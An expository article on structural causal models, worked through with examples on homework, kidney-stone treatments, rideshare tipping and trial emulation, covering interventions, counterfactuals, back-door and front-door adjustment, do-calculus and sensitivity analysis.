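# Structural causal models as transparent world models: interventions, counterfactuals and their limits

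## What a structural causal model is and what it can answer

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of a system that gives each quantity a name and an equation for computing it from its direct causes and a random term. The random term stands for whatever the modeller left out. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use SCMs to predict what an action would do, and to work out what would have happened in a particular case had someone acted differently. A statistical model that only predicts one measurement from others is not enough for either task. For example, it may capture that streets full of umbrellas tend to be wet, but it cannot represent that handing out umbrellas does not cause rain.

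The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first diagrams of this kind around 1920, with arrows for hereditary and environmental influences on guinea pigs. In 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo represented a policy as a change to one equation in a system, with the others left unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl joined the equations to the diagrams in the 1990s and added a notation for actions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Pearl credits a slide Peter Spirtes showed in Uppsala in 1991, which showed how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable.

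An SCM is also one kind of world model, which is a much looser term. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and test actions on them before acting. AI researchers took up the idea, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, opens by acknowledging that the field has no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. For causal questions, it is enough to define a world model broadly, as a model that an agent or analyst uses to predict how an environment behaves, including how it responds to actions.

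### Learned simulators and named variables

Most of what AI researchers now call world models are neural networks trained on recorded experience. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, give the general form. At time t an agent receives an observation oₜ (a camera frame, say), takes an action aₜ and collects a reward rₜ. The network maintains an internal state sₜ, a list of numbers meant to summarise everything in the history so far that matters for the future, and it learns the distribution

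P(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ).

When the agent cannot see the whole environment, a second component, the encoder, infers sₜ from past observations and actions. The best-known systems built this way are the Dreamer series, agents that learn by trial and reward. The model predicts possible futures from the current state, and the agent practises in them, then applies what it learns to the real task.

Training optimizes the numbers in sₜ to be jointly useful for prediction but gives them no fixed meaning, and any arrangement that predicts well is as good as any other. The speed of a ball might be spread over dozens of coordinates in one training run and over different ones in the next. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if the ball were heavier has to find out whether and where the network encodes mass, then change only that. This hardly matters for many purposes. *A Definition and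 Roadmap for World Models* notes that a model built for prediction can be less interpretable as long as its forward simulation is accurate and controllable.

Such a simulator is causal in a limited sense, because the action aₜ is one of its inputs. If the agent picked its own actions during training, the network has learned something about what those actions do, but it has no way to represent interventions on anything else.

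With an SCM somebody chooses the variables first, names them, and then writes down or estimates an equation for each. Take a school that gives students different amounts of after-school encouragement, at random. Call the amount of encouragement X, the amount of homework a student does H, and the exam score Y, and measure each on a scale where zero is the average. Suppose the equations are

X = U_X

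H = 0.5X + U_H

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

where U_X, U_H and U_Y are independent random terms, each with a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Encouragement reaches the exam score by two routes. One unit of it adds 0.7 directly, and it also adds half a unit of homework, worth another 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total effect is 0.9. Anyone can read that off the page, and nobody could read the equivalent off Dreamer's state vector.

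### The definition

Bareinboim and colleagues define an SCM as a package of four things:

- a set U of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines;
- a set F of functions, one for each endogenous variable;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the exogenous variables.

The function for variable Vᵢ takes the form vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of Vᵢ's direct causes, or "parents", and uᵢ for its own exogenous noise. Each function is a mechanism. In the school example, U contains the three random terms, V contains X, H and Y, and the three equations make up F.

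The arrow in that formula shows the direction of causation, although many texts (and the equations above) use an ordinary equals sign. Algebra lets us rearrange H = 0.5X + U_H to give X in terms of H, but doing homework does not cause the school to encourage students.

The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from P(U). The values of U determine every other value, so one setting of U corresponds to one particular student on one particular occasion. The probability of an observable event is the sum of the probabilities of all the settings of U that lead to it.

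Every SCM has a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function uses it. Here the arrows are X → H, X → Y and H → Y. The graph doesn't show the size or shape of an effect, so a linear effect of 0.4 and a complicated nonlinear effect produce the same arrow. Most of the graph's assumptions about the world are in the arrows it leaves out. For example, the lack of an arrow from Y to H means that changing a student's exam score would not change the homework that came before it.

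The usual definition forbids loops, so no variable can be among its own causes. An SCM can still represent feedback over time. If each variable has one copy per term, this term's score can influence next term's homework, and the SCM becomes a simulator that runs forward step by step, much as Dreamer's does. Some systems still fit awkwardly. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe a ring of dominoes in which each piece can knock over either neighbour. The arrows' directions depend on which domino someone pushes and which way, so no single loop-free graph describes the ring beforehand.

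The most important further assumption is that one mechanism can be changed while the others stay as they were. Lange and Kording point out that the phrase "independent mechanisms" combines this assumption with a statistical one, that learning about one mechanism gives no information about another. The statistical assumption is useful for algorithms that learn causal models from data, but it is often unhelpful because similar things tend to have similar mechanisms. Someone who has used toggle switches, for example, will make a good guess about an unfamiliar push button on the wall of a dark room. Predicting the effect of an action requires only that mechanisms can be changed separately.

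That can fail too. Lange and Kording report an objection from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and other critics that people divide many real systems into parts even though no physically possible action would change one part alone. For example, if the school orders every student to do far more homework, it may also exhaust them, which would change the equation for exam scores as well as the equation for homework. The calculation below assumes that only the homework equation changes, so it would not accurately describe what the school did.

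### Seeing homework and setting homework

Suppose a teacher finds a student with H = 2 in the records and wants to predict the student's exam score. Doing that much homework is evidence of encouragement, so the teacher must first work out how much encouragement to expect.

The variance of H is 0.5² × 1 + 1 = 1.25, and the covariance of X and H is 0.5. For normal variables the best prediction of X from H is the covariance divided by the variance of H, times the observed value, which gives (0.5 / 1.25) × 2 = 0.8. The noise term U_Y has nothing to do with H, so its expected value stays at 0. Putting these into the equation for Y:

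E[Y | H = 2] = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 2 + 0 = 0.56 + 0.8 = 1.36.

Now suppose the school sets every student's homework to 2. In the model this means crossing out the equation H = 0.5X + U_H and writing H = 2 in its place. The other two equations stay. Homework no longer carries any information about encouragement, since everyone does the same amount, so the expected value of X is just its average, 0:

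E[Y | do(H = 2)] = 0.7 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0 = 0.8.

Pearl's notation do(H = 2) means that H is set to 2 from outside, rather than observed to be 2. The two answers differ by 0.56, entirely because encouragement raises homework and also raises scores directly. Encouragement is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together beyond any effect of one on the other. A head teacher who read 1.36 as the benefit of compulsory homework would overestimate it.

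The same calculation has a general form. Because the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution of the three variables splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(x, h, y) = P(x) · P(h | x) · P(y | x, h).

Setting H = 2 deletes the factor P(h | x), fixes h at 2 in what remains, and leaves the other factors untouched:

P(x, y | do(H = 2)) = P(x) · P(y | x, h = 2).

For any number of variables, the truncated factorisation gives the distribution after do(Vₖ = v) as the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except Vₖ for outcomes in which Vₖ equals v, and zero otherwise. Seeing h = 2 and setting h = 2 use the same mechanism for the exam score, P(y | x, h = 2), and differ only in how they average over encouragement, X. When we see h = 2, we weight each level of X by P(x | h = 2), its share among students who happen to do that much homework, whereas when we set h = 2, we weight it by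 P(x), its share in the whole school.

Lange and Kording generalize the formula by putting a new factor in place of the deleted one. This version covers gentler actions than fixing a value, such as halving the influence of encouragement on homework.

For encouragement itself, the two calculations agree. The predicted average score is 0.9 whether we see X = 1 or set X = 1, because the school assigned encouragement at random and nothing else in the model influences it. A randomised trial relies on this agreement. The experimenter replaces the mechanism that normally decides who gets a treatment with a coin toss, so seeing the treatment and setting it give the same prediction.

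### What one student would have scored

So far the answers have been averages over many students. We can also use the SCM to answer a question about one student whose score we already know, such as what a student with X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5 would have scored had H been 2. This takes three steps.

1. Abduction. Work back from what happened to the student's noise terms. U_X = 0.5. U_H = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. U_Y = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75.
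2. Intervention. Replace the equation for H with H = 2, as before.
3. Prediction. Run the altered model with this student's own noise terms: Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9.

The student would have scored 1.9. If we knew only that the school set homework to 2, the expected score would be 0.8. If we also knew that the student's encouragement was 0.5, it would be 0.35 + 0.8 = 1.15. The remaining 0.75 is U_Y, which we can infer only from the actual exam result. It might reflect a good memory or a good night's sleep, and the calculation assumes it would have been the same with more homework.

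The evidence often does not determine the noise terms exactly. Abduction then produces a probability distribution over them, and the prediction is an average over that distribution. Suppose the school has lost everything except the exam score of 1.5. Given that score, the expected value of X is about 0.69 and the expected value of U_Y is about 0.76, so the expected score with homework set to 2 is 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.8 + 0.76, or about 2.04. This is higher than the earlier 1.9 because a student known only to have scored 1.5 probably had a homework value below 1, so setting it to 2 raises the score by more.

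### Three levels of question

The three homework calculations belong to what Bareinboim and colleagues call Pearl's Causal Hierarchy. Seeing, or association, concerns what one observation implies about another, such as how well students who do a lot of homework score. Doing, or intervention, concerns the result of an action, such as how students would score if the school set the amount of homework they did. Imagining, or counterfactuals, concerns a case already observed, such as how a particular student would have scored with a different amount of homework, given everything that in fact happened. In notation, P(y | h) is a seeing quantity and P(y | do(h)) is a doing quantity, while a counterfactual needs an expression such as P(Y_{H=2} | H = 1, Y = 1.5), which includes two incompatible amounts of homework.

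The scheme has been stable for years. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note from Pearl's group, presents it in a table that uses aspirin and headaches as the example, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) prints nearly the same table. Versions differ only in a column for machine learning. Under doing, Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), while *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* lists multi-armed bandits, a simpler problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Both leave the machine-learning cell for imagining empty.

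Questions at different levels can have opposite answers. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a disease and a drug for it. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance, and all of them survive if they take the drug, while 70% survive if they don't. The other patients all die if they take the drug, and 30% survive if they don't. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which in this model occurs only in resistant people.

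Giving the drug to everyone would leave 25% of patients alive, and giving it to no one would leave 40%. In the records, though, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. Counterfactuals show why the doctors were right to prescribe as they did. Among untreated patients who died, the drug would have saved about 2%, and among untreated patients who survived, it would have killed about 90%. All of these numbers come from one table of the 16 possible settings of the noise terms.

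A fully specified SCM lets anyone compute the answer to every such question, but analysts rarely have one and must work from data. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every SCM, knowing all the answers at one level leaves some answers at the next level undetermined. Here "almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is an SCM in which one variable simply copies another, where experiments also determine the counterfactuals. In general, though, answering questions at a higher level requires assumptions that the lower-level data do not supply.

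### Where a causal Bayesian network stops

A causal Bayesian network is closely related to an SCM. It has the same graph, but in place of a function and a noise term, each variable has a table or formula for its probabilities given its parents. For the exam score, the network would specify that Y has a normal distribution with mean 0.7x + 0.4h and variance 1.

That is enough for interventions, since the truncated factorisation uses only those conditional probabilities. It gives 0.8 for do(H = 2), as the SCM does. The counterfactual about the single student, however, requires inferring U_Y from the actual exam and carrying it over to the imagined one, and the network contains no U_Y.

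The network doesn't determine how to put the noise back, because several different SCMs fit it. Suppose U_Y measures a taste for improvising, which raises the scores of lightly prepared students and lowers the scores of anyone who has drilled past H = 1.5 by the same amount. The equation for the score becomes Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y when H is at most 1.5, and Y = 0.7X + 0.4H − U_Y when H is higher. The bell curve is symmetric, so switching the sign of U_Y leaves its distribution unchanged. The records and the results of every possible experiment therefore look the same as before.

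The student's counterfactual score changes. This student did one unit of homework, so U_Y = 0.75, as before. With H = 2, improvising now lowers the score, giving 0.35 + 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.4 instead of the 1.9 from the original equations.

Bareinboim and colleagues use a starker pair of models to show why counterfactuals need more than experiments. In one model a treatment has no effect on anyone, and in the other it saves half the patients and kills the other half. Treated and untreated groups recover at the same rate in both. But the models disagree about what would have happened to a patient who died after treatment if that patient had not been treated. Under the first model the patient would certainly have died anyway, while under the second the patient would certainly have lived.

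*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) matches a type of model to each level: an ordinary Bayesian network for association, a causal Bayesian network for intervention and an SCM for counterfactuals, with stricter assumptions at each level. Lange and Kording think this separates the last two too sharply. They argue that a model can answer counterfactuals if it has unobserved terms that one can infer from the case at hand, and that a causal Bayesian network may include such terms too. The three steps for computing a counterfactual then work on it without any deterministic functions.

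They are right about the procedure. But any randomness left in such a network's conditional probabilities is redrawn in the imagined case, so the answer depends on how much of the student's luck the modeller represented as a variable. Someone still has to supply that information, and in an SCM they have to write all of it down.

### Readable, traceable, true

People often recommend causal models on the grounds that they are transparent. Three separate claims hide in that word.

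One test of transparency is whether a person can read the model's parts. The school model passes easily because its three variables have ordinary names, and a person can tell that 0.4 is supposed to be the gain in exam score from one more unit of homework. Readability depends on keeping the functions simple. If a mechanism is itself a large neural network, a person can still read the graph but not that mechanism.

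Another is that a person can trace an answer back through the parts. The counterfactual score of 1.9 is the sum of 0.35 from encouragement, 0.8 from homework and 0.75 from U_Y, which represents everything else that affected this student's score. Anyone who doubts the result can identify the part they disagree with, change it and recalculate. If the effect of homework is really 0.2, homework contributes only 0.4, U_Y rises to 0.95 when recalculated from the student's record, and the answer becomes 1.7.

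These two claims follow from the form of the model. The claim a school would care about is the third, that the model is true of the world, and this does not follow from the model's form.

Imagine that homework has no effect on exam scores at all. Some students are more motivated than others, and motivation, which nobody measured, leads them both to do homework and to score well. Write M for motivation, give it a standard normal distribution, and let the equations be

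H = 0.5X + M

Y = 0.9X + 0.4M + U_Y.

These equations produce exactly the same records as the original model. Substituting the original equation for H into the original equation for Y gives Y = 0.9X + 0.4U_H + U_Y, which is the new equation for Y with U_H in place of M. A student seen with H = 2 still has an expected score of 1.36. But setting homework to 2 now gives an average score of 0, and the student who scored 1.5 would have scored 1.5 regardless of homework.

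| Model | Expected score when H = 2 is seen | Average score when H = 2 is set | The student's score had H been 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 1.36 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Improvising helps, then hurts | 1.36 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Motivation drives homework and scores | 1.36 | 0 | 1.5 |

All three models are short enough to read in a minute, and anyone can trace how each number in the table was calculated, but at most one of the models describes the school accurately.

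If motivation is the real explanation, the original model was wrong to assume that U_H and U_Y were independent. Lange and Kording call independence among unobserved factors "a modeling approximation or a convenient fiction" and warn against confusing useful properties of a model with true properties of the world. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, likewise stresses that all causal and counterfactual claims are conditional. The student would have scored 1.9 if the equations are right and the noise terms are independent.

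The readable form does help somewhat here. The independence assumption is explicit, so a teacher who has never heard of an SCM can object that keen students do more homework and also do better in exams. It is hard to see how the teacher could raise that objection to a vector of unnamed numbers. Whether anyone raises it still depends on who reads the model and what they know about students.

If the school ran an experiment that set homework to 2 for a randomly chosen group, an average near 0.8 would count against the motivation model, and an average near 0 would rule out the other two. No experiment would distinguish the original equations from the improvising ones. A school with only its past records cannot choose between 0.8 and 0 without assumptions from outside the data. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) makes the general point that studying interventions requires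 assumptions beyond those that suffice for studying associations.

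## Kidney stone treatments: predicting an intervention from past records

Like the school, hospitals often have only past records to go on. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compares ways of removing kidney stones in 1,052 patients. Open surgery, in which a surgeon exposes the kidney, was used for 350 patients. Another 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole method that removes the stone through a small cut in the skin. (Most of the others had a newer ultrasound treatment, which I leave aside.) A treatment counted as a success if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and the keyhole method in 83%.

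The machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, in *Confounding* (2018), splits the same patients by the size of their stones.

| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole method | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole treatment on both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. Large stones are harder to clear by either method, and doctors tried to avoid major surgery unless the stone was large. Three quarters of the surgery patients had large stones, compared with under a quarter of the keyhole patients. The overall column therefore compares surgery on mostly hard cases with keyhole treatment of mostly easy ones.

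### Back-door adjustment

Write S for stone size, T for treatment and Y for success. The doctors' account gives the causal graph S → T, S → Y and T → Y, which makes stone size a confounder. The joint distribution is P(s) · P(t | s) · P(y | t, s), and giving every patient treatment t deletes the middle factor, just as setting homework did in the school example. Summing what remains over stone sizes gives the back-door adjustment formula:

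P(y | do(t)) = Σₛ P(y | t, s) · P(s).

Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. The predicted success rates are

Surgery for everyone: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833

Keyhole for everyone: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779

By coincidence, the adjusted success rates are almost exactly the raw ones with the treatments swapped. The model can also be used to evaluate mixed policies. Using keyhole treatment for small stones and surgery for large ones, a stricter version of what the doctors did, would succeed about 80% of the time. That is about three percentage points lower than surgery for everyone, but it would spare half the patients a major operation, a trade-off many patients would probably accept.

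The records cover only 700 patients, so a rough 95% confidence interval for surgery's 5.4-point advantage is wide, from −1 to +12 points. The example illustrates the method well, but it is fairly weak evidence that surgery works better.

With more variables, an analyst needs a rule for choosing what to adjust for. To apply Pearl's back-door criterion, the analyst traces every path between treatment and outcome, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path through a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) is open, meaning it carries association, until we hold B fixed. A path through a collider (A → B ← C) is closed until we hold B, or something B affects, fixed. For example, if a hospital admits only people who have a large stone or a fever, any inpatient without a fever must have a large stone, even if stones and fevers are unrelated in the town.

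A set of variables meets the criterion if it contains no effect of the treatment and closes every path that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Here the only such path is T ← S → Y, and holding stone size fixed closes it.

### The same table under another graph

The same 700 records would support a different conclusion if the hospital had chosen treatments by coin toss and S had recorded infection after the procedure instead of stone size. The graph would then be T → S → Y together with T → Y. Infection would be one of the ways the treatment affects the outcome, and nothing would confound the comparison, so the raw figures of 78% and 83% would be right and the keyhole method would be better.

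Adjusting for S would still give 83% and 78%, but those numbers would apply to surgery with its infection rate reduced to the average of the two groups, which no choice of treatment can achieve.

The counts are identical in both stories. We prefer the first because we know that stones have a size before anyone treats them. Knowing that a variable precedes treatment isn't always enough to justify adjusting for it, because the variable can be a collider. If one hidden factor affects both the variable and the treatment, and another affects both the variable and the outcome, adjusting for the variable opens a path between treatment and outcome that was closed. More records of the same kind may not help us choose between graphs, but experiments can, as they do in gene regulation.

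The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues generalizes this point to the three levels of question. For seeing and doing, it means that for almost every SCM, there is another with the same observational probabilities but a different prediction for some intervention. A larger sample would not show which SCM is right, because the theorem already assumes that the analyst knows those probabilities exactly.

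Observational data can still be useful. The rival models may agree on the intervention the hospital cares about and disagree on another, and knowing part of the graph may be enough to predict the effect of the one that matters to the hospital.

The kidney records rule out some answers even without a graph. Surgery succeeded for 273 of the 350 patients who had it. If the other 350 had also had surgery, it might have succeeded for any number of them, from none to all. If everyone had surgery, the success rate would therefore be between 39% and 89%. For the keyhole method, the range is 41% to 91%. The difference could be anything from 52 points in favour of the keyhole method to 48 points in favour of surgery. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range always spans 100 points and includes zero, so the records cannot show which treatment is better without further assumptions.

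### The assumptions behind the 83%

Identification means showing that the stated assumptions and the available kind of data determine a single answer to a causal question. Back-door adjustment identifies the two success rates if four assumptions hold.

The most contentious assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among patients with stones of the same size, nothing else influences both the treatment and the outcome. Bottou suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon might violate this assumption, since it could affect both which procedure a patient gets and how well it goes. The date of treatment might also violate it. The treatments took place between 1972 and 1985, and if the keyhole method became more common while aftercare was improving, some of its apparent success would be due to the aftercare. Accounting for either factor could reverse the conclusion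 again. The same problem affects any log of actions that somebody chose for a reason, including the logs of software agents.

Positivity requires every treatment to occur at every stone size. If doctors had treated all large stones with surgery, no keyhole patients would have had large stones, so the 69% could not be calculated and the formula would be missing a value. An analyst could extrapolate from small stones, but that would be a guess about the mechanism. Even when every combination occurs, having few patients in one of them can make the estimate imprecise. Only 80 patients had keyhole treatment for large stones, and they account for more than half of the statistical variance in the comparison.

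The treatments also have to be well defined. "Open surgery" covers several procedures, so the 83% applies to the mix that surgeons in a group of London hospitals used at the time. A hospital that uses a different mix may get a different result.

Finally, one patient's treatment must not affect another patient's outcome, an assumption statisticians call no interference. Operating on all 700 patients would double the demand for open surgery, and longer waits or more tired surgeons might lower everyone's chances. This effect would not appear in records from hospitals that operated on half of these patients. As with the school whose compulsory homework exhausts its students, the intervention would then change the mechanism for success, which the model assumes stays the same.

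The causal graph represents only the assumption about confounding, by leaving out a common cause. The analyst has to state the other three assumptions separately, so a reader who checks only the arrows has not checked the whole argument.

### Front-door adjustment

Sometimes analysts know that a confounder exists but have not measured it. Pearl showed in 1995 that they can still identify the treatment's effect if the treatment works entirely through a measurable intermediate variable, called a mediator. Let X be the treatment, M the mediator, Y the outcome and U the hidden confounder. The graph is X → M → Y, with U → X and U → Y. Identification also requires that nothing confounds X and M, and that nothing confounds M and Y once X is fixed.

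The joint distribution is

P(u, x, m, y) = P(u) · P(x | u) · P(m | x) · P(y | m, u).

Setting X to x deletes P(x | u), which leaves

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) · Σᵤ P(u) · P(y | m, u).

The inner sum still contains U. To remove it, group people by the treatment x′ that they actually took. Within a group, M carries no information about U, because M depends only on X and its own noise. Averaging P(y | m, u) over the members of a group therefore gives P(y | m, x′), which is observable. Weighting the groups by their size gives the front-door formula:

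P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) · Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) · P(x′).

In a linear model, this means multiplying the effect of X on M by the effect of M on Y with X held fixed.

In Pearl's usual example, smoking deposits tar in the lungs, and the tar causes cancer. In *The Paper of How*, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) recount the objections that smoking may cause cancer by routes other than tar, and that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer. They found only two published applications in the social sciences, and in both cases the researchers admitted that the assumptions did not hold.

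The paper's own application uses 95.7 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Passengers could agree to share the car for a lower fare. They tipped on 20.4% of ordinary rides but only 8.7% of rides they had agreed to share. Drivers tend to blame sharing itself, but thrifty people may be more likely to choose the cheaper option and less likely to tip. The data contain no measure of thrift.

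The mediator is whether the passenger actually shared the ride, which happened on 70% of the rides where they had agreed to. Sharing depends on who else nearby wants to go the same way. Bellemare and colleagues argue that whether it happens is as good as random among rides with the same fare, between the same two areas, in the same two-hour slot.

A standard regression with those controls associates agreeing to share with a 6.3-point drop in the chance of a tip. The front-door estimate is a much smaller drop of about 0.8 points. Agreeing raises the chance of actually sharing by 67.7 points, and actually sharing lowers the chance of a tip by 1.15 points, so the two effects multiply to 0.677 × 1.15, or about 0.8. This estimate applies only to passengers who agreed to share. An average over all passengers would also require data on passengers who declined but shared anyway, and there were none.

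Bellemare and colleagues attribute the other 5.5 points to the kind of person who agrees to share, which I think is the weakest step in the argument. Accepting a discount might itself make people want to economise on the tip, whether or not anyone else gets in. The 5.5 points would then include that effect, and these data cannot separate it from thrift. The lower fare could also reduce tips, because people often tip a percentage, but Bellemare and colleagues control for the fare and report that the overall result survives without that control. The conclusion that sharing hardly matters still assumes that agreeing to share affects tips only through sharing itself.

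### The rules of do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus is a general method that uses three rules to turn an expression about an action into one about observations. In each rule, "separated" means that every path between Y and Z is closed when we hold X and W fixed. Each letter can stand for a set of variables.

1. Ignore an observation. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and Z are separated after we delete the arrows into X.
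2. Exchange an action for an observation. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y and Z are separated after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. Ignore an action. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and Z are separated after we delete the arrows into X, and then the arrows into every variable in Z that is not a direct or indirect cause of anything in W.

For the kidney stones, ordinary probability gives

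P(y | do(t)) = Σₛ P(y | do(t), s) · P(s | do(t)).

Rule 3 turns P(s | do(t)) into P(s), because treatment does not change the stone's original size. Rule 2 turns P(y | do(t), s) into P(y | t, s), because once we delete the arrows out of T, the only path left between T and Y runs through S, which we hold fixed. The result is the back-door formula again. The front-door formula also follows from the rules, in more steps.

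The rules are complete, meaning that if a graph and observational data identify an effect, some sequence of these rules and the ordinary rules of probability will produce a formula for it. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (2008), by Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl, characterises exactly which questions are answerable and gives algorithms that find the formulas. When the algorithm fails, no other method would succeed from the same graph and data. The simplest failure occurs when a treatment and an outcome have a hidden common cause and nothing else is measured.

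Completeness concerns only what can be identified from the graph alone. An extra assumption, such as that all effects are linear, can make more effects identifiable. Completeness also does not guarantee that the graph is right or that there are enough patients to use the formula.

### Comparing the answers with randomised trials

Researchers can test such predictions in medicine by trying to reproduce the results of randomised trials from ordinary health records. In the largest coordinated attempt, RCT-DUPLICATE, researchers tried to emulate 32 drug trials with data from three US insurance databases (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023).

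For each trial, the team found patients who had just started one of the drugs and met the trial's entry criteria as closely as the data allowed. They then matched patients on a propensity score, the estimated probability of receiving one drug rather than the other given a patient's characteristics. This is a practical way to do back-door adjustment with more than 100 variables. The team registered each protocol before comparing outcomes.

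Across the trials, the correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82. The database estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 66% of cases. For the 16 trials whose design the team could imitate closely, the correlation was 0.93, and for the other 16 it was 0.53. These are best-case figures, since the team picked trials that insurance data seemed able to reproduce, and it defined "closely" only after seeing how the work had gone. The overall correlation is also sensitive to outliers, ranging from 0.44 to 0.86 when one or two of them are removed.

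Individual trials show what adjustment can and cannot do. The hazard ratios below compare how quickly a bad outcome occurs in the two groups. A value below 1 favours the drug under study.

| Trial | Records, before matching | Records, after matching | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
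| IMPACT (lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

HORIZON-PFT follows the same pattern as the kidney stone example. The drug looks slightly harmful in the raw records but helpful after adjustment, and the trial found that it helps. For SAVOR-TIMI, the comparison based on records probably has hidden confounding. The trial used a placebo, but nobody gets a placebo in ordinary care, so the team compared the drug with a much cheaper established one. Insurance claims contain little information about income, which may affect both who gets the expensive drug and how healthy they are.

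The IMPACT trial and the study of patient records were not really comparing the same treatments. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual maintenance therapy when it began, and stopping can itself make lung disease worse for a while. The records describe patients starting a drug in ordinary care. Adjusting for confounders would not remove this difference.

A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It collected 106 comparisons from 49 studies, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between observational and trial estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest imitations. The observational estimates showed no clear bias on average, but about four in ten differed from the trial's by more than 20%.

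I would not assume that a careful design removes most of the error. Heyard and colleagues, in *Design differences explain variation in results*, did trace much of the disagreement in 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE comparisons to three design differences: treatment that started in hospital, maintenance therapy that stopped at randomisation, and drugs that took time to work. But in the larger sample, the design features that Wang, Tang and colleagues kept in their final model explained only about 10% of the variation.

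Another weakness of nearly all these comparisons is that the analysts could look up the right answer. Predicting a trial's result before it is known is a better test. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) covers seven such predictions, six of which now have a trial result. Four of the six agreed within the margin expected from chance, although one of those trials stopped early and its result was too imprecise to be much of a test.

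The most impressive prediction was for SOUL, a trial of oral semaglutide in people with diabetes. The raw records gave a hazard ratio of 0.54, adjustment changed it to 0.85, and the trial found 0.86. For GRADE, another diabetes trial, the records showed no difference (1.01), but the trial found a clear one (0.79). The team had already rated GRADE as hard to imitate. It had rated its imitation of COBRRA-VTE, a trial of blood thinners, as close, but it predicted 0.67 and the trial found 0.44.

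Six trials are too few to give a reliable success rate. An older comparison by Hemkens and colleagues, which Wang, Tang and colleagues summarise, looked at 16 cases where a study of routine health data came out before the trial. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment. They were not designed to imitate trials, so better design may account for some of the improvement since then.

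### Sensitivity analysis

A critic can always suggest another hidden confounder. Sensitivity analysis responds by calculating how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

The experienced surgeons Bottou mentions could account for all of surgery's apparent advantage. Suppose that, for stones of either size, having an experienced surgeon raises the success rate of either treatment by 18 percentage points, and that experienced surgeons carried out 80% of the open operations and 50% of the keyhole ones. The difference in experience would then add 0.18 × 0.30 = 0.054 to surgery's success rate relative to the keyhole treatment, which is the whole advantage. Neither assumption seems outlandish, so the conclusion that surgery works better is not robust.

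The statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used a related argument in 1959 to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. Imagine that smoking is harmless and that a hidden trait explains the whole association. If p₁ is the share of smokers with the trait, p₀ the share of non-smokers with it, and r₁ and r₀ the cancer risks with and without it, then

risk in smokers / risk in non-smokers = [r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)] / [r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀)].

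When r₁ is larger than r₀, this ratio cannot exceed either p₁/p₀ or r₁/r₀. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers and multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine, and nobody had a plausible candidate.

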